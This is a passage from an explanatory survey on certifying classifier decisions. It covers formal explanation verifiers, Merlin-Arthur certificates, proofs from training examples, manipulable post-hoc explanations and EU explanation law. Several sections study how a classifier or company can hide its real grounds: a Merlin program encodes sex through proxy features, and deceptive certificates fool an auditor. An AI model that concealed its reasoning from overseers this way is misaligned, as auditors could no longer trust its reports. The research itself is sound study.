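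Earlier methods kept a pixel fixed when the verifier ran out of time. With that rule, the 7-layer network needed about four hours per digit and produced reasons of 452 pixels, all undecided. De Palma and Urban instead let undecided pixels keep varying while the program tests the others. This makes it easier to find inputs with a different label, and the program found one for 207 of the 457 pixels.

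The resulting set is still a proven sufficient reason, but it may not be minimal. Some undecided pixels may be unnecessary. Some of the 207 may be unnecessary too, because the label changed when each of them varied together with the undecided pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues free many pixels at once. For each rival class *i*, their program calculates *bᵢ*, an upper bound on the rival's lead before any pixel varies, and *cᵢⱼ*, the most that freeing pixel *j* could add to that lead. It can free a whole batch *A* if, for every rival,

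*bᵢ* + Σ over *j* in *A* of *cᵢⱼ* ≤ 0

The sum covers the joint effect that separate tests miss. These bounds are quick to compute. Any batch that passes is safe, but the bounds can be so loose that a safe batch fails. The researchers therefore finish with VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact solver. The table compares this combination with VeriX+ alone on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs.

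| Network | Pixels, VeriX+ alone | Pixels, combined | Time, VeriX+ alone | Time, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 224 | 13.9 s | 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 114 | 56.7 s | 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56.2 s | 9.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 s | 138.1 s |

The researchers say their explanations are consistently smaller, but the third row is an exception. They also tried a small residual network on CIFAR-10, where the exact solver ran out of time or memory. A single round of their method freed only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving an explanation of 548 pixels. The full procedure adds a step that should only be able to free more pixels, but they report only 241 freed and don't explain the drop.

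Kolárik and colleagues speed up the solver by fixing some of the network's internal units in the on or off state they have for the actual input. They report explanations for deep networks that earlier logic-based methods couldn't handle. Their explanations can also describe relationships between features instead of fixing each feature's value. For the three-bit model, such an explanation could be "the bits add up to at least 2", which is more general but no longer identifies the forged bit. Kolárik and colleagues say the formulas for real networks are still large and complex and need further processing before people can read them.

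These methods are still far from handling the largest models. De Palma and Urban tested convolutional networks trained in a way that made them easier to verify, and still call them small compared with those in many real applications. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) says that verification doesn't yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and that verifiers often have numerical tolerances. Kolárik and colleagues' solver works with exact real numbers, but computers round the numbers when they run a network. A proof about the equations may therefore not cover an input extremely close to a boundary.

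A reason can be shorter if it only has to make the label highly probable, rather than guarantee it. Marques-Silva describes this as a response to people's limited ability to take in long explanations. But the shorter reason may leave out the attack. In the three-bit model, three of the four inputs whose first bit is 1 get the label 1. A user who accepts a probability of 75% could therefore get "the first bit is 1" as the reason for the forged input's label, with no mention of the forged bit.

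### Guarantees that a map stays stable

Some researchers offer guarantees for attribution maps instead. One kind limits how much a map can change when the input changes slightly, as Dombrowski and colleagues' curvature bound does for the direction of the gradient. Such a limit doesn't guarantee that the map is correct, since a method that marked the centre of every picture would give perfectly stable maps without using the model.

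Gan and Ji (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, offer a statistical guarantee by calculating a confidence interval for each feature's score, using any attribution method. Their method also produces a smoothed map, which they found much more stable than the original map and about as faithful. If the original is unfaithful, the smoothed map probably is too. A confidence interval is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the worst change an attacker could make, although Gan and Ji report that their method helped against attackers who knew about it.

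Other papers use "stability" to describe how a model's output behaves when the set of features marked as explanatory changes. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) provides a guarantee of this kind. It is closer to a sufficient reason, but it applies to a smoothed version of the classifier, for which the paper reports a small loss of accuracy. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that such methods need heavy smoothing and often give overly cautious guarantees. They offer a probabilistic guarantee that works with any attribution method, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. Either guarantee could hold for a wrong label, because it concerns only how the model responds to the marked features.

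Sometimes a faithful explanation has to change. Before the attack on the three-bit model, the label was 0 and the minimal reason for it was "the second and third bits are 0". After the attacker flipped one bit, the label became 1 and the minimal reason became "the first and second bits are 1". A method that kept the old explanation would have been stable but wrong, since the second bit was no longer 0.

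## Certificates that a wrong label should lack

Every label a classifier gives has a sufficient reason, even a label that an attacker has forced, so finding a sufficient reason is no evidence that the label is right. A certificate is more useful if it is hard or impossible to produce for a wrong label. To achieve this, researchers have proposed testing the classifier against a program that looks for misleading evidence, or proving the label from training examples.

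### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) use three programs in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Merlin receives the whole image and selects a small part of it, called a feature, that supports the correct class. Morgana receives the same image and selects a feature that supports a wrong class. Arthur receives one feature, without any sign of which program sent it, and outputs a class or "don't know".

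Morgana is there to stop Merlin and Arthur from developing a code. Suppose every picture of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send the sea from every boat picture and the sky from every island picture. Arthur would soon get every label right, although neither feature distinguishes a boat from an island. Once Morgana starts sending the sky from boat pictures, Arthur does better to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, and Merlin has to send part of a boat.

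The researchers measure two rates on test images. Completeness is how often Arthur gives the correct class when shown Merlin's feature. Soundness is how often Arthur gives either the correct class or "don't know" when shown Morgana's feature. Neither rate is enough alone, since a program that always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness and zero completeness.

These rates give a lower bound on how informative Merlin's features are. Pick a random image, let Merlin select a feature from it, and find all the images that contain the same feature. The share of them that belong to the first image's class, averaged over many starting images, is Merlin's precision. With two classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

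precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − *r*ε_s / (1 − ε_c + *r*ε_s/*B*), where *r* = κ/α

Here ε_c is the completeness error and ε_s is the soundness error, each taken for the class where it is higher. *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller.

The remaining two quantities are harder to determine. The relative success rate, α, is computed only over images that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully. It compares how often Morgana exploits such features in the wrong class with how often Merlin succeeds in the right one. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, is large when some set of features is spread thinly over many images of one class but concentrated in a few images of the other.

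A made-up dataset from the paper shows why κ matters. One class contains six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other contains one picture of each fruit, and one picture of all six fish. If Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur misclassifies only the two group pictures, so both error rates are 1/7. But each fish appears in exactly one picture of each class, so its precision is only 0.5. In this dataset κ is 6, which gives a lower bound on precision of 0.36, below the actual value.

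The table below applies the formula to two classes of equal size with both error rates at 5%.

| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.44 |

A Morgana that succeeds a sixth as often as Merlin weakens the guarantee as much as a κ of 6 does. Nobody can currently confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. It can't exceed the number of possible features in an image, but that limit is too high to be useful. A 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has roughly 784 possible features if every feature is a square of fixed size, and with a κ that large, a 5% soundness error leaves no guarantee. The researchers therefore assume that κ and α are moderate and test whether the results fit that assumption.

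### What the experiments found

Handwritten digits are simple enough for the same small feature to occur in several images, so precision can be estimated by counting. Wäldchen and colleagues trained the three programs to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. With κ and α treated as moderate constants, the bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large features and much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the classes when given only a few pixels. In one example, 13 images shared a feature that Merlin had selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s.

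In another experiment, the researchers tried to make the system hide its reasons. Using census records, they trained it to accept only men, let Merlin send one feature per person, and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". When they ignored soundness, Merlin avoided the penalty with a code, sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A heavier penalty stopped that, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, so the system was no longer discriminating.

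Post-hoc methods did much worse on the same task. For each of six attribution methods, the researchers retrained an ordinary network to keep the attribution of "sex" low, but every network still separated men from women with over 98% accuracy.

The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the records because both strongly indicate sex. With both restored, the system reached 71% accuracy under the heavier penalty, mostly by sending "relationship". This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees that features are informative but not that they are acceptable grounds for a decision. An auditor would still have to recognise "relationship" as a stand-in for sex.

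### Deceiving an auditor

A company might supply both Merlin and Arthur, while an auditor brings a separate Morgana to measure soundness. The company could then try to exploit a high κ, as in the fish and fruit example, to make both rates look good with features that carry little information about the class. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves that finding the most deceptive choice of features is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP.

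The proof turns a known hard problem into this one. The known problem is to choose *k* points in a network so that as many lines as possible run between them. Wäldchen makes each point an image outside the class and each line a pair of images inside it. Merlin can certify each pair with an honest feature found only in those two images, or with a deceptive one that also occurs in the images for the line's two end points. Morgana can fool Arthur on every end-point image that contains a deceptive feature, and the soundness requirement allows only *k* such images. Merlin therefore deceives most by choosing the *k* points with the most lines between them.

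If a further conjecture about dense networks holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of about *m*^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where *m* is the number of available features. With 100 million features, that factor is only about 10, so the result does not rule out an efficient algorithm that always achieves a tenth of the maximum.

The result also concerns the worst case, and Wäldchen warns that deception might still be easy on typical data. Neural networks routinely solve classification problems that are NP-hard in the worst case. A company that assembles the dataset might not need to search, because it could plant a fish and fruit pattern and remember where it is. The proof offers some reassurance about a company that has to work with data it didn't choose.

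In this kind of audit, Wäldchen suggests using the company's past decisions as the correct labels. A certificate with high soundness then shows that the features caused those decisions, but not that the decisions were right or justified.

### Concepts instead of pixels

Merlin-Arthur classifiers that select pixels work poorly on complicated photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026; system first released in 2025) has Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead. For photographs, CLIP scores how well the image matches each concept in a fixed vocabulary of phrases. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 concepts, and Arthur sees only those concepts and their scores. The table compares this system with the pixel version and with ResNet-50, an ordinary network. COCOLogic is a set of photographs sorted by logical rules about their contents.

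| Dataset | ResNet-50 accuracy | Pixel version: completeness | Pixel version: soundness | Concept version: completeness | Concept version: soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 99.7% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 97.7% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

This is a large improvement, and on two of the datasets the system is more accurate than the ordinary network. The concepts are also easier to read than a scatter of pixels. But Turan and colleagues measured the high soundness figures against the Morgana they had trained, so the figures aren't proofs, and they say the figures don't cover an arbitrary worst-case adversary.

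They also do not calculate the bound on precision. CLIP's scores are continuous and two photographs almost never share the same 32 values, so there is nothing to count. They treat the theory as a motivation for the design. *Trust but Verify* (2026) goes further and states that its scheme for language models has no formal soundness or completeness, since the model acting as prover may argue persuasively for a wrong answer. It relies instead on measurements such as the difference in accuracy between the answers the verifier accepts and those it rejects.

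### Inputs that someone has altered

The soundness rates above come from unattacked test images. Morgana can hide most of an image but can't change its pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues compare soundness with adversarial robustness because both require that a small manipulation not produce a wrong class, but a classifier can have one without the other. The patch on the bulldog photograph is a feature that no ordinary test image contains. Because Arthur is also a neural network, an attacker may be able to compute a patch that makes it output "soccer ball". The patch would then be a real part of the photograph and a certificate for the wrong label.

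The paper includes a limit on how far the measured rates carry over to other data. With probability 1 − η, the true error rates exceed the measured ones by at most

ε_dist + √(ln(4/η) / 2*N*)

where *N* is the number of test images, which I take here as the number in each class, and ε_dist is the distance between the test data and the data in actual use.

 ε_dist is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources of data give to any set of images. With 10,000 test images per class and η at 5%, the square root is about 0.015. But if every image in use has a patch and no test image does, ε_dist is 1 and the limit is useless.

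If attackers alter only one image in 1,000 in each class and the rest resemble the test data, ε_dist is at most 0.001. The average error rate then barely changes, but Arthur could still be wrong on every attacked image, so a low average gives little assurance about any one suspicious photograph.

Turan and colleagues report a milder case in which a rate measured on one kind of data does not hold on another. They trained their system on artificial scenes containing a shortcut, an irrelevant detail such as a grey cube that appeared with a particular class. Accuracy was 99.4% on new scenes with the same shortcut and 94.2% on scenes without it. When 5% of the training scenes lacked the shortcut, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. The experiment involved no attack, and a deliberate one could cause a much larger drop.

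The concept version has another weak point, because CLIP scores the concepts before Merlin selects any. An attacker who raises CLIP's score for "ball" gives Merlin a false concept to send to Arthur, who never sees the picture. This is a realistic concern because *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* found that small changes to an image can flip CLIP's own labels.

Developers could let Morgana alter the image as well as select from it. The measured soundness would then cover the kinds of alteration they tried, but it would still depend on how thoroughly Morgana had searched. Carlini's repeated attempts against AmI show that persistence can make a large difference.

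### Certificates made of training examples

The certificates in Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025), *Proofs as Explanations*, don't depend on the input resembling any test data. The two parties first agree on a class of rules, such as all linear classifiers, and on a number *b* of errors to allow for. A certificate for giving input *x* the label *y* is then a set of training examples that meets two conditions:

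- at least one rule in the class makes no more than *b* errors on the set;
- every rule in the class that makes no more than *b* errors on the set gives *x* the label *y*.

Without the first condition, a set of examples too contradictory for any rule to fit would certify every label.

For example, suppose a number is positive if it is at or above an unknown threshold and negative otherwise, and someone wants to certify that 6 is positive.

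| Errors allowed | Training examples | Cut-offs still possible | Is 6 certified as positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Positive at 5 | 5 or lower | Yes |
| 1 | Positive at 5 | Any | No |
| 1 | Positives at 5 and 7 | 7 or lower | No |
| 1 | Positives at 5 and 5.5 | 5.5 or lower | Yes |

In the second row, the label at 5 might be the one error, so the cut-off could be 8. In the last row, any cut-off above 6 would make both examples wrong, which is one error too many. If the examples all fit a single cut-off, certifying 6 with one error allowed always takes two positive examples at or below 6. (Contradictory examples can sometimes replace one of them. With positives at 5 and 6.5 and a negative at 7, the only single error that explains the data is the negative, so the positive at 5 must be right.)

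### Why a wrong label has no certificate

The guarantee rests on two assumptions: the true rule belongs to the agreed class, and at most *b* of the training examples are corrupted. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The true rule disagrees only with corrupted examples, so it makes at most *b* errors on the whole training set and at most *b* on any part of it.
2. A certificate is part of the training set, so the true rule is among the rules that make at most *b* errors on it.
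3. All those rules give *x* the label *y*, so the true rule does too, and *y* is the correct label.

A wrong label therefore can't have a certificate, no matter who selected the examples, how hard they searched, or whether an attacker altered *x*. An attacker also can't break the guarantee by adding correctly labelled examples to the training set, since the true rule makes no errors on them.

Such a certificate is a full justification for the label, provided the assumptions hold. It isn't a causal account, because the proof doesn't depend on how a particular classifier reached the label. A classifier could give the right label for a bad reason and the certificate would be just as valid.

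If either assumption fails, a wrong label can have a certificate that passes every check. Suppose the true cut-off is 8 and an attacker adds false positives at 5 and 5.5. With one error allowed, these two examples certify 6 as positive. The same thing happens without corruption if the true rule isn't a threshold. If numbers are positive only between 4 and 5.5, a correctly labelled 5 certifies 6 as positive when no errors are allowed. The recipient can check the certificate's logic but can't tell from its examples whether the assumptions are true.

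### True labels without certificates

A system that follows this scheme has to abstain when neither label has a certificate. If no errors are allowed, the lowest positive example is 5 and the highest negative example is 3, the data can't prove which label is true for any number between them. Allowing for more errors widens this range. A missing certificate is therefore poor evidence that someone has attacked the input.

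A better method can't avoid these abstentions under the same assumptions. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), which introduced this kind of guarantee, proves that the region where all the low-error rules agree is the largest that any learner with the guarantee can cover. Outside that region, at least two low-error rules disagree, and either could be the true one.

More data helps, but slowly for inputs near the boundary. Blum and colleagues define a certificate coefficient, ε_x. Take all the rules that get *x* wrong, find the one that agrees best with the true rule, and ε_x is the probability that those two disagree on a random example. The number of training examples that suffices is of the order of

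(*b* + *d* log(1/ε_x) + log(1/δ)) / ε_x

where δ is the acceptable chance of failure and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of rules is. Suppose the true cut-off is 4 and the training examples are spread evenly between 0 and 10. For *x* = 6, ε_x is 0.2, and with no errors allowed, 14 examples give a 95% chance of a certificate. For *x* = 4.1, ε_x is 0.01 and it takes 299.

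Certificates can also be long. If every rule labels exactly one of *n* items positive, proving that a particular item is the positive one takes negative examples of all the other *n* − 1. For linear classifiers with *d* inputs and no constant term, *d* examples are enough when no errors are allowed, however large the training set. In general, with no errors allowed, the worst-case length is one less than the size of the largest minimal contradiction. A minimal contradiction is a set of labelled examples that no rule fits, but that some rule would fit if any one example were removed. Adding *x* with the opposite label to a shortest certificate produces such a set.

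Allowing up to *b* errors makes certificates longer still. Every certificate needs at least *b* + 1 examples, because no rule can make more than *b* errors on *b* or fewer examples. If the training set contains *b* + 1 copies of *x*, all with the same label, those copies are enough.

### Image networks

For very flexible classes of rules, copies of the input may be the only certificates available. If a class can fit any labelling of the data, for every rule that fits the training set and labels *x* positive, another fits equally well and labels it negative. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, describe the original guarantee as vacuous here, because the learner must abstain wherever two rules with no training errors disagree. They propose a modified guarantee that can still be useful for such classes.

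Image networks are close to this extreme. They can memorise shuffled labels, as those trained by Adebayo and colleagues did, so fitting the training data does little to determine what a network does on other inputs. Checking a certificate would also be hard. The solvers that find sufficient reasons search over inputs to one fixed network and already scale poorly to large networks, whereas checking a certificate would require a search over all the networks in the class.

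A smaller class of rules makes certificates possible but the assumption less believable. For example, suppose the class contains only linear rules on the 512 values that ResNet-18 computes just before its class scores. If the rules have no constant term and no errors are allowed, a certificate that a photograph shows a soccer ball needs at most 512 training images. But an attacker could try to change the bulldog photograph until its 512 values lay among those of real soccer balls. Every linear rule that fitted the soccer balls would then label the bulldog "soccer ball", so the wrong label would have a certificate. The proof would be valid, but its first assumption would be false, because no linear rule on those values could label both the soccer balls and the altered bulldog correctly.

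## Whether interpretability tools can certify a decision

Certifying a decision means establishing, to a third party's satisfaction, that a label is correct or that a system reached it in an acceptable way. Engineers also call a label "certified" when small changes to the input can't alter it. These three meanings require different evidence, and a label can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

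Evidence that a label is correct has to come from outside the model. Anyone can look at the bulldog, and a pathologist can examine a biopsy. When nobody can check each case, tests on examples with known answers give an error rate, but a low average rate doesn't settle any single case. Some labels can't be checked at all. If a bank refuses a loan because its model predicts a default, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. (A certificate made of training examples can prove a label correct, but only if its assumptions hold.)

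Certifying that small changes to an input wouldn't change its label requires a proof that every input within a stated distance gets the same label. Solvers can prove this for fairly small networks. A wrong label can also be certified, because an attacker may push the bulldog photograph so far past the decision boundary that every image within the stated distance is also labeled "soccer ball".

Certifying that a system reached a decision acceptably requires a standard for which grounds are acceptable and knowledge of the grounds that produced the decision. The standard comes from law, medical practice or company policy. An explanation can supply the knowledge only if it is faithful, because a merely plausible explanation could hide an unacceptable ground.

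| Meaning of "certify" | Evidence needed | Bulldog labelled "soccer ball" | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label is correct | An independent check | Fails at a glance | Usually impossible to check |
| The label survives small changes | A proof that covers every nearby input | May pass | May pass |
| The system reached it acceptably | A standard, and a faithful account of the grounds | Fails, because the cause is a pattern in the corner | Depends on the grounds |

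### When the explainer has something to hide

Banks, employers and courts mostly need the third kind of certification, and the organisation that made the decision usually supplies the explanation. As Bordt and colleagues argue, a bank that expects a complaint can pick whichever plausible explanation suits it. It doesn't have to lie or tamper with anything, because it chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model and the comparison data.

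The effect of the explanation method is clearest in four explanations of one prediction, made with LIME, DiCE and two versions of SHAP. The model used records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right for 87% of test cases. One version of SHAP gave the person's age a large role, while DiCE ranked capital gains, the profits from selling investments, highest. If a lender used such a model, an explanation that named age might support a complaint of discrimination, and one that named capital gains probably wouldn't.

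Bordt and colleagues took this person from the first few in the test set, and they note that two methods often agree in part. One could also object that the methods measure different things, so they don't really contradict each other. The researchers accept this and say it is their point, because the bank chooses which question its explanation answers.

Whoever runs these tools can also change the explanation by changing the settings. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies of the input it makes and how heavily it weights the ones closest to the original. Counterfactual methods depend on how they measure the distance between two people. On a German credit dataset with 20 facts about each person, researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual. A bank could give an applicant whichever explanation was least embarrassing to the bank.

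A bank also chooses which model to use, and several may be about equally accurate. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On the German data, two models had accuracies of 76% and 74%. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that reversed the first model's decision also reversed the second's. These differences aren't necessarily errors, because the two models may rely on different facts. But a bank that prefers one set of explanations can pick the model that produces it, and an examiner would struggle to prove that the bank should have used the other model.

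SHAP also needs a reference group, and changing it can move nearly all the attribution from one feature to another. Bordt and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset, and a made-up lender shows how it works. Suppose the lender's score is

income − 20 × group

where income is in thousands of euros, and "group" is 1 for members of a disfavoured minority and 0 for everyone else. An applicant from the minority earns 30, so the score is 10. Among the lender's applicants, members of the minority earn 40 on average and the others earn 20, and there are equally many of each.

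| Reference group | Average score | Attribution of income | Attribution of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants only | 20 | −10 | 0 |
| All applicants | 20 | 0 | −10 |

Both rows are correct SHAP values and obey the sum rule. Using the first row, the lender can truthfully report that group membership contributed nothing compared with similar applicants, even though the formula deducts 20 points from every member of the minority.

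People can often learn whom to trust when they deal with the same expert for years. A doctor whose explanations keep turning out wrong loses patients, and so has a reason to explain honestly. Bordt and colleagues point out that this only works if the recipient can test the explanations and the relationship lasts. A rejected applicant usually gets one explanation and cannot test it.

### Testing the decisions directly

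An outside examiner could test explanations on the applicant's behalf. Suppose the examiner can send made-up applicants to the bank's system and see the decision and explanation for each. To check a claim that income mattered, the examiner changes the income and sees whether the decision changes. But with the same access, the examiner can also change the applicant's group and watch the score. In the example above, one such query raises the score from 10 to 30, revealing the effect of group that was hidden in the first row of the table.

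Bordt and colleagues conclude that once an examiner can query the system, the bank's explanations are redundant. The examiner should choose an independent set of test cases and measure discrimination directly, for example by comparing how often the system approves people from different groups. Access to the source code and training data would help the examiner rule out deliberate tampering, but it wouldn't settle which of several reasonable explanations to accept.

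This seems right for discrimination across many decisions, with some limits. Queries can miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger, such as the one in the backdoored malware detector. A dishonest company could also answer the examiner's queries with a different model from the one it uses on customers, so the examiner needs evidence that the two are the same. Most applicants also have no examiner, and want to know what to dispute in a single decision.

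Explanations can still help an examiner decide what to test. If a map marks the corner of the bulldog photograph, the examiner has a good reason to restore that corner and run the classifier again. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, but they think it matters that the examiner designs and runs them.

### Models people can read

Another answer is to stop using models that need a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If a simple explanatory model agrees with the original on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%. If it agreed on every case, nobody would need the original. (This argument applies best to explanations that are themselves small models. An attribution map makes no predictions that could agree or disagree.)

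Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. The main example is a short list of rules for predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest in three cases:

- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20;
- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

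Otherwise it predicts no arrest. According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. The first rule openly uses the defendant's sex, so a defence lawyer can see this and object to it without first having to establish whether SHAP or LIME is the better method.

A readable model therefore makes it much easier to certify how a system reached its decision, but the label can still be wrong. If someone falsifies a defendant's record, the rules will give a wrong prediction for a clear reason, as the three-bit model did with its forged bit. The owner can also still choose among several about equally accurate readable models, though everyone can see what the chosen one does.

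Images are harder, because a rule about single pixels means nothing to a reader. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities. The comparison is part of the calculation that produces the label. But the network measures similarity using its internal values, so an attacker could try to make the pattern in the corner resemble a soccer ball by that measure while it looks like noise to a person.

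Bordt and colleagues expect inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, and expect that much of their criticism of post-hoc explanations would therefore not apply to them. As of 2022, however, they knew of no research that had tested such models in settings where the parties have opposing interests. They also warn that requiring these models could hold back innovation.

### Doctors, developers and a third party

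In medicine, the company that supplies a model and the doctor who uses it usually want the same thing, so a misleading choice of explanation is less likely. Even so, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues against relying on explanations of individual predictions. A heatmap may mark part of a lung on an X-ray, but the doctor still has to guess whether the model responded to signs of pneumonia, the edge of the heart or a flaw in the image.

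They recommend thorough testing on patients from the hospital concerned and from elsewhere. Doctors already prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. This is certification in the first sense, applied to the average patient. It makes sense for ordinary use, but a trial on unaltered scans gives little evidence of how the classifier will perform on a scan that an attacker has altered.

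Defenders of post-hoc explanations can reply that this is too much to expect of such explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree that the explanations are useful for debugging, for scientific discovery and in other work where everyone has the same goal. Developers have no incentive to mislead themselves, so they can try several methods, discard the ones that don't help and test any ideas they get from the rest.

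An attacked input is not clearly a cooperative or an adversarial case. A hospital and its supplier may cooperate fully while an outsider alters the scan. Neither has a motive to choose a misleading explanation, but the attacker may have chosen the explanation for them. Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't cover this case, because their adversary is the party that provides the explanation.

Noppel and Wressnegger still hope that explanations can become a defence in such cases, and they say the most pressing question in the field is which guarantees are possible. Researchers have proposed far fewer defences against attacks on explanations than against attacks on labels alone. They also use "robustness" for several different properties, so two methods described as robust may offer quite different protection.

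Even honest developers can weaken the evidence that a map provides. Some train a model to make its maps match regions that people have marked as relevant, hoping it will stop relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this closely resembles how an attacker retrains a model to produce a chosen map. The training may have taught the model to use the right region or only to produce a map that highlights it. A certifier should therefore give little weight to a map that the developers used as a training target. For example, the Grad-CAM maps of GAIN also failed to highlight modified patches, even though that network was trained with outlines of objects.

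### What European law asks for

European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation and is fairly specific about fully automated decisions. The leading ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. But the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

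The case concerned Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, even when the system is complex. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to understand which data the system used. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

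The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. A plausible account of some other procedure wouldn't satisfy them, and the Court told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how the real assessment had produced its result. The Court also made clear that the purpose of the explanation is to let people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it.

The ruling is less clear about how anyone would check that an explanation is accurate. The Vienna court that referred the case worried that the right would be useless if companies could supply false information. Its expert wanted the customer to receive the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so she could test the explanation. The Court of Justice didn't adopt that list or set another test for accuracy. If a company says the information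 contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access because a trade secret is involved.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A true counterfactual is faithful only in the sense that it correctly states what the system would have done. But each person in the German credit data had more than 100 of them, and the Court didn't specify which ones a company must give.

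The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds two relevant duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 86, as given on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must give people affected by a decision "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so it can also apply when a bank employee decides on the basis of a model's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

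According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the company that supplies a high-risk system must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and state the accuracy and robustness that deployers can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. They need to describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable".

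In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act, partly because technical standards were late. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the data informs the person | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer informs the person affected | 2 August 2026 |
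| AI Act, Article 13, for listed uses such as employment and education | The supplier informs the deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13, for certain regulated products and their safety components | The supplier informs the deployer | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 applies from August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. The July amendments didn't postpone the article, but they did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

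Many existing systems may stay outside these duties for longer, because the amended Act generally covers operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 of the AI Act mentions faithfulness. An explanation could be clear, and even seem meaningful, without describing what the model did. However, a court might read "meaningful" in Article 86 as the Court of Justice read it in the GDPR, and the "main elements of the decision taken" most naturally means the real ones. The word "correct" in Article 13 applies to the instructions that come with the system, not to the explanation of a particular output. Only the GDPR rule, as the Court interprets it, clearly requires an explanation to match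 the procedure actually used. None of the three provisions requires a particular explanation method, a measure of faithfulness or proof that the decision was right.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) applies these rules to credit scoring and finds the available explanation methods inadequate. It argues for a broad reading of "explanation" and for "justifiable AI", which would give people the rationale or supporting evidence for a decision. This fits the Court's emphasis on contesting decisions.

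### Tools that look inside the network

Attribution maps describe how an output depends on its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the steps in between. They look for patterns of internal activity that stand for recognisable concepts, trace how these patterns affect one another, and switch some of them off to see whether the output changes. Most of this work now concerns language models rather than image classifiers.

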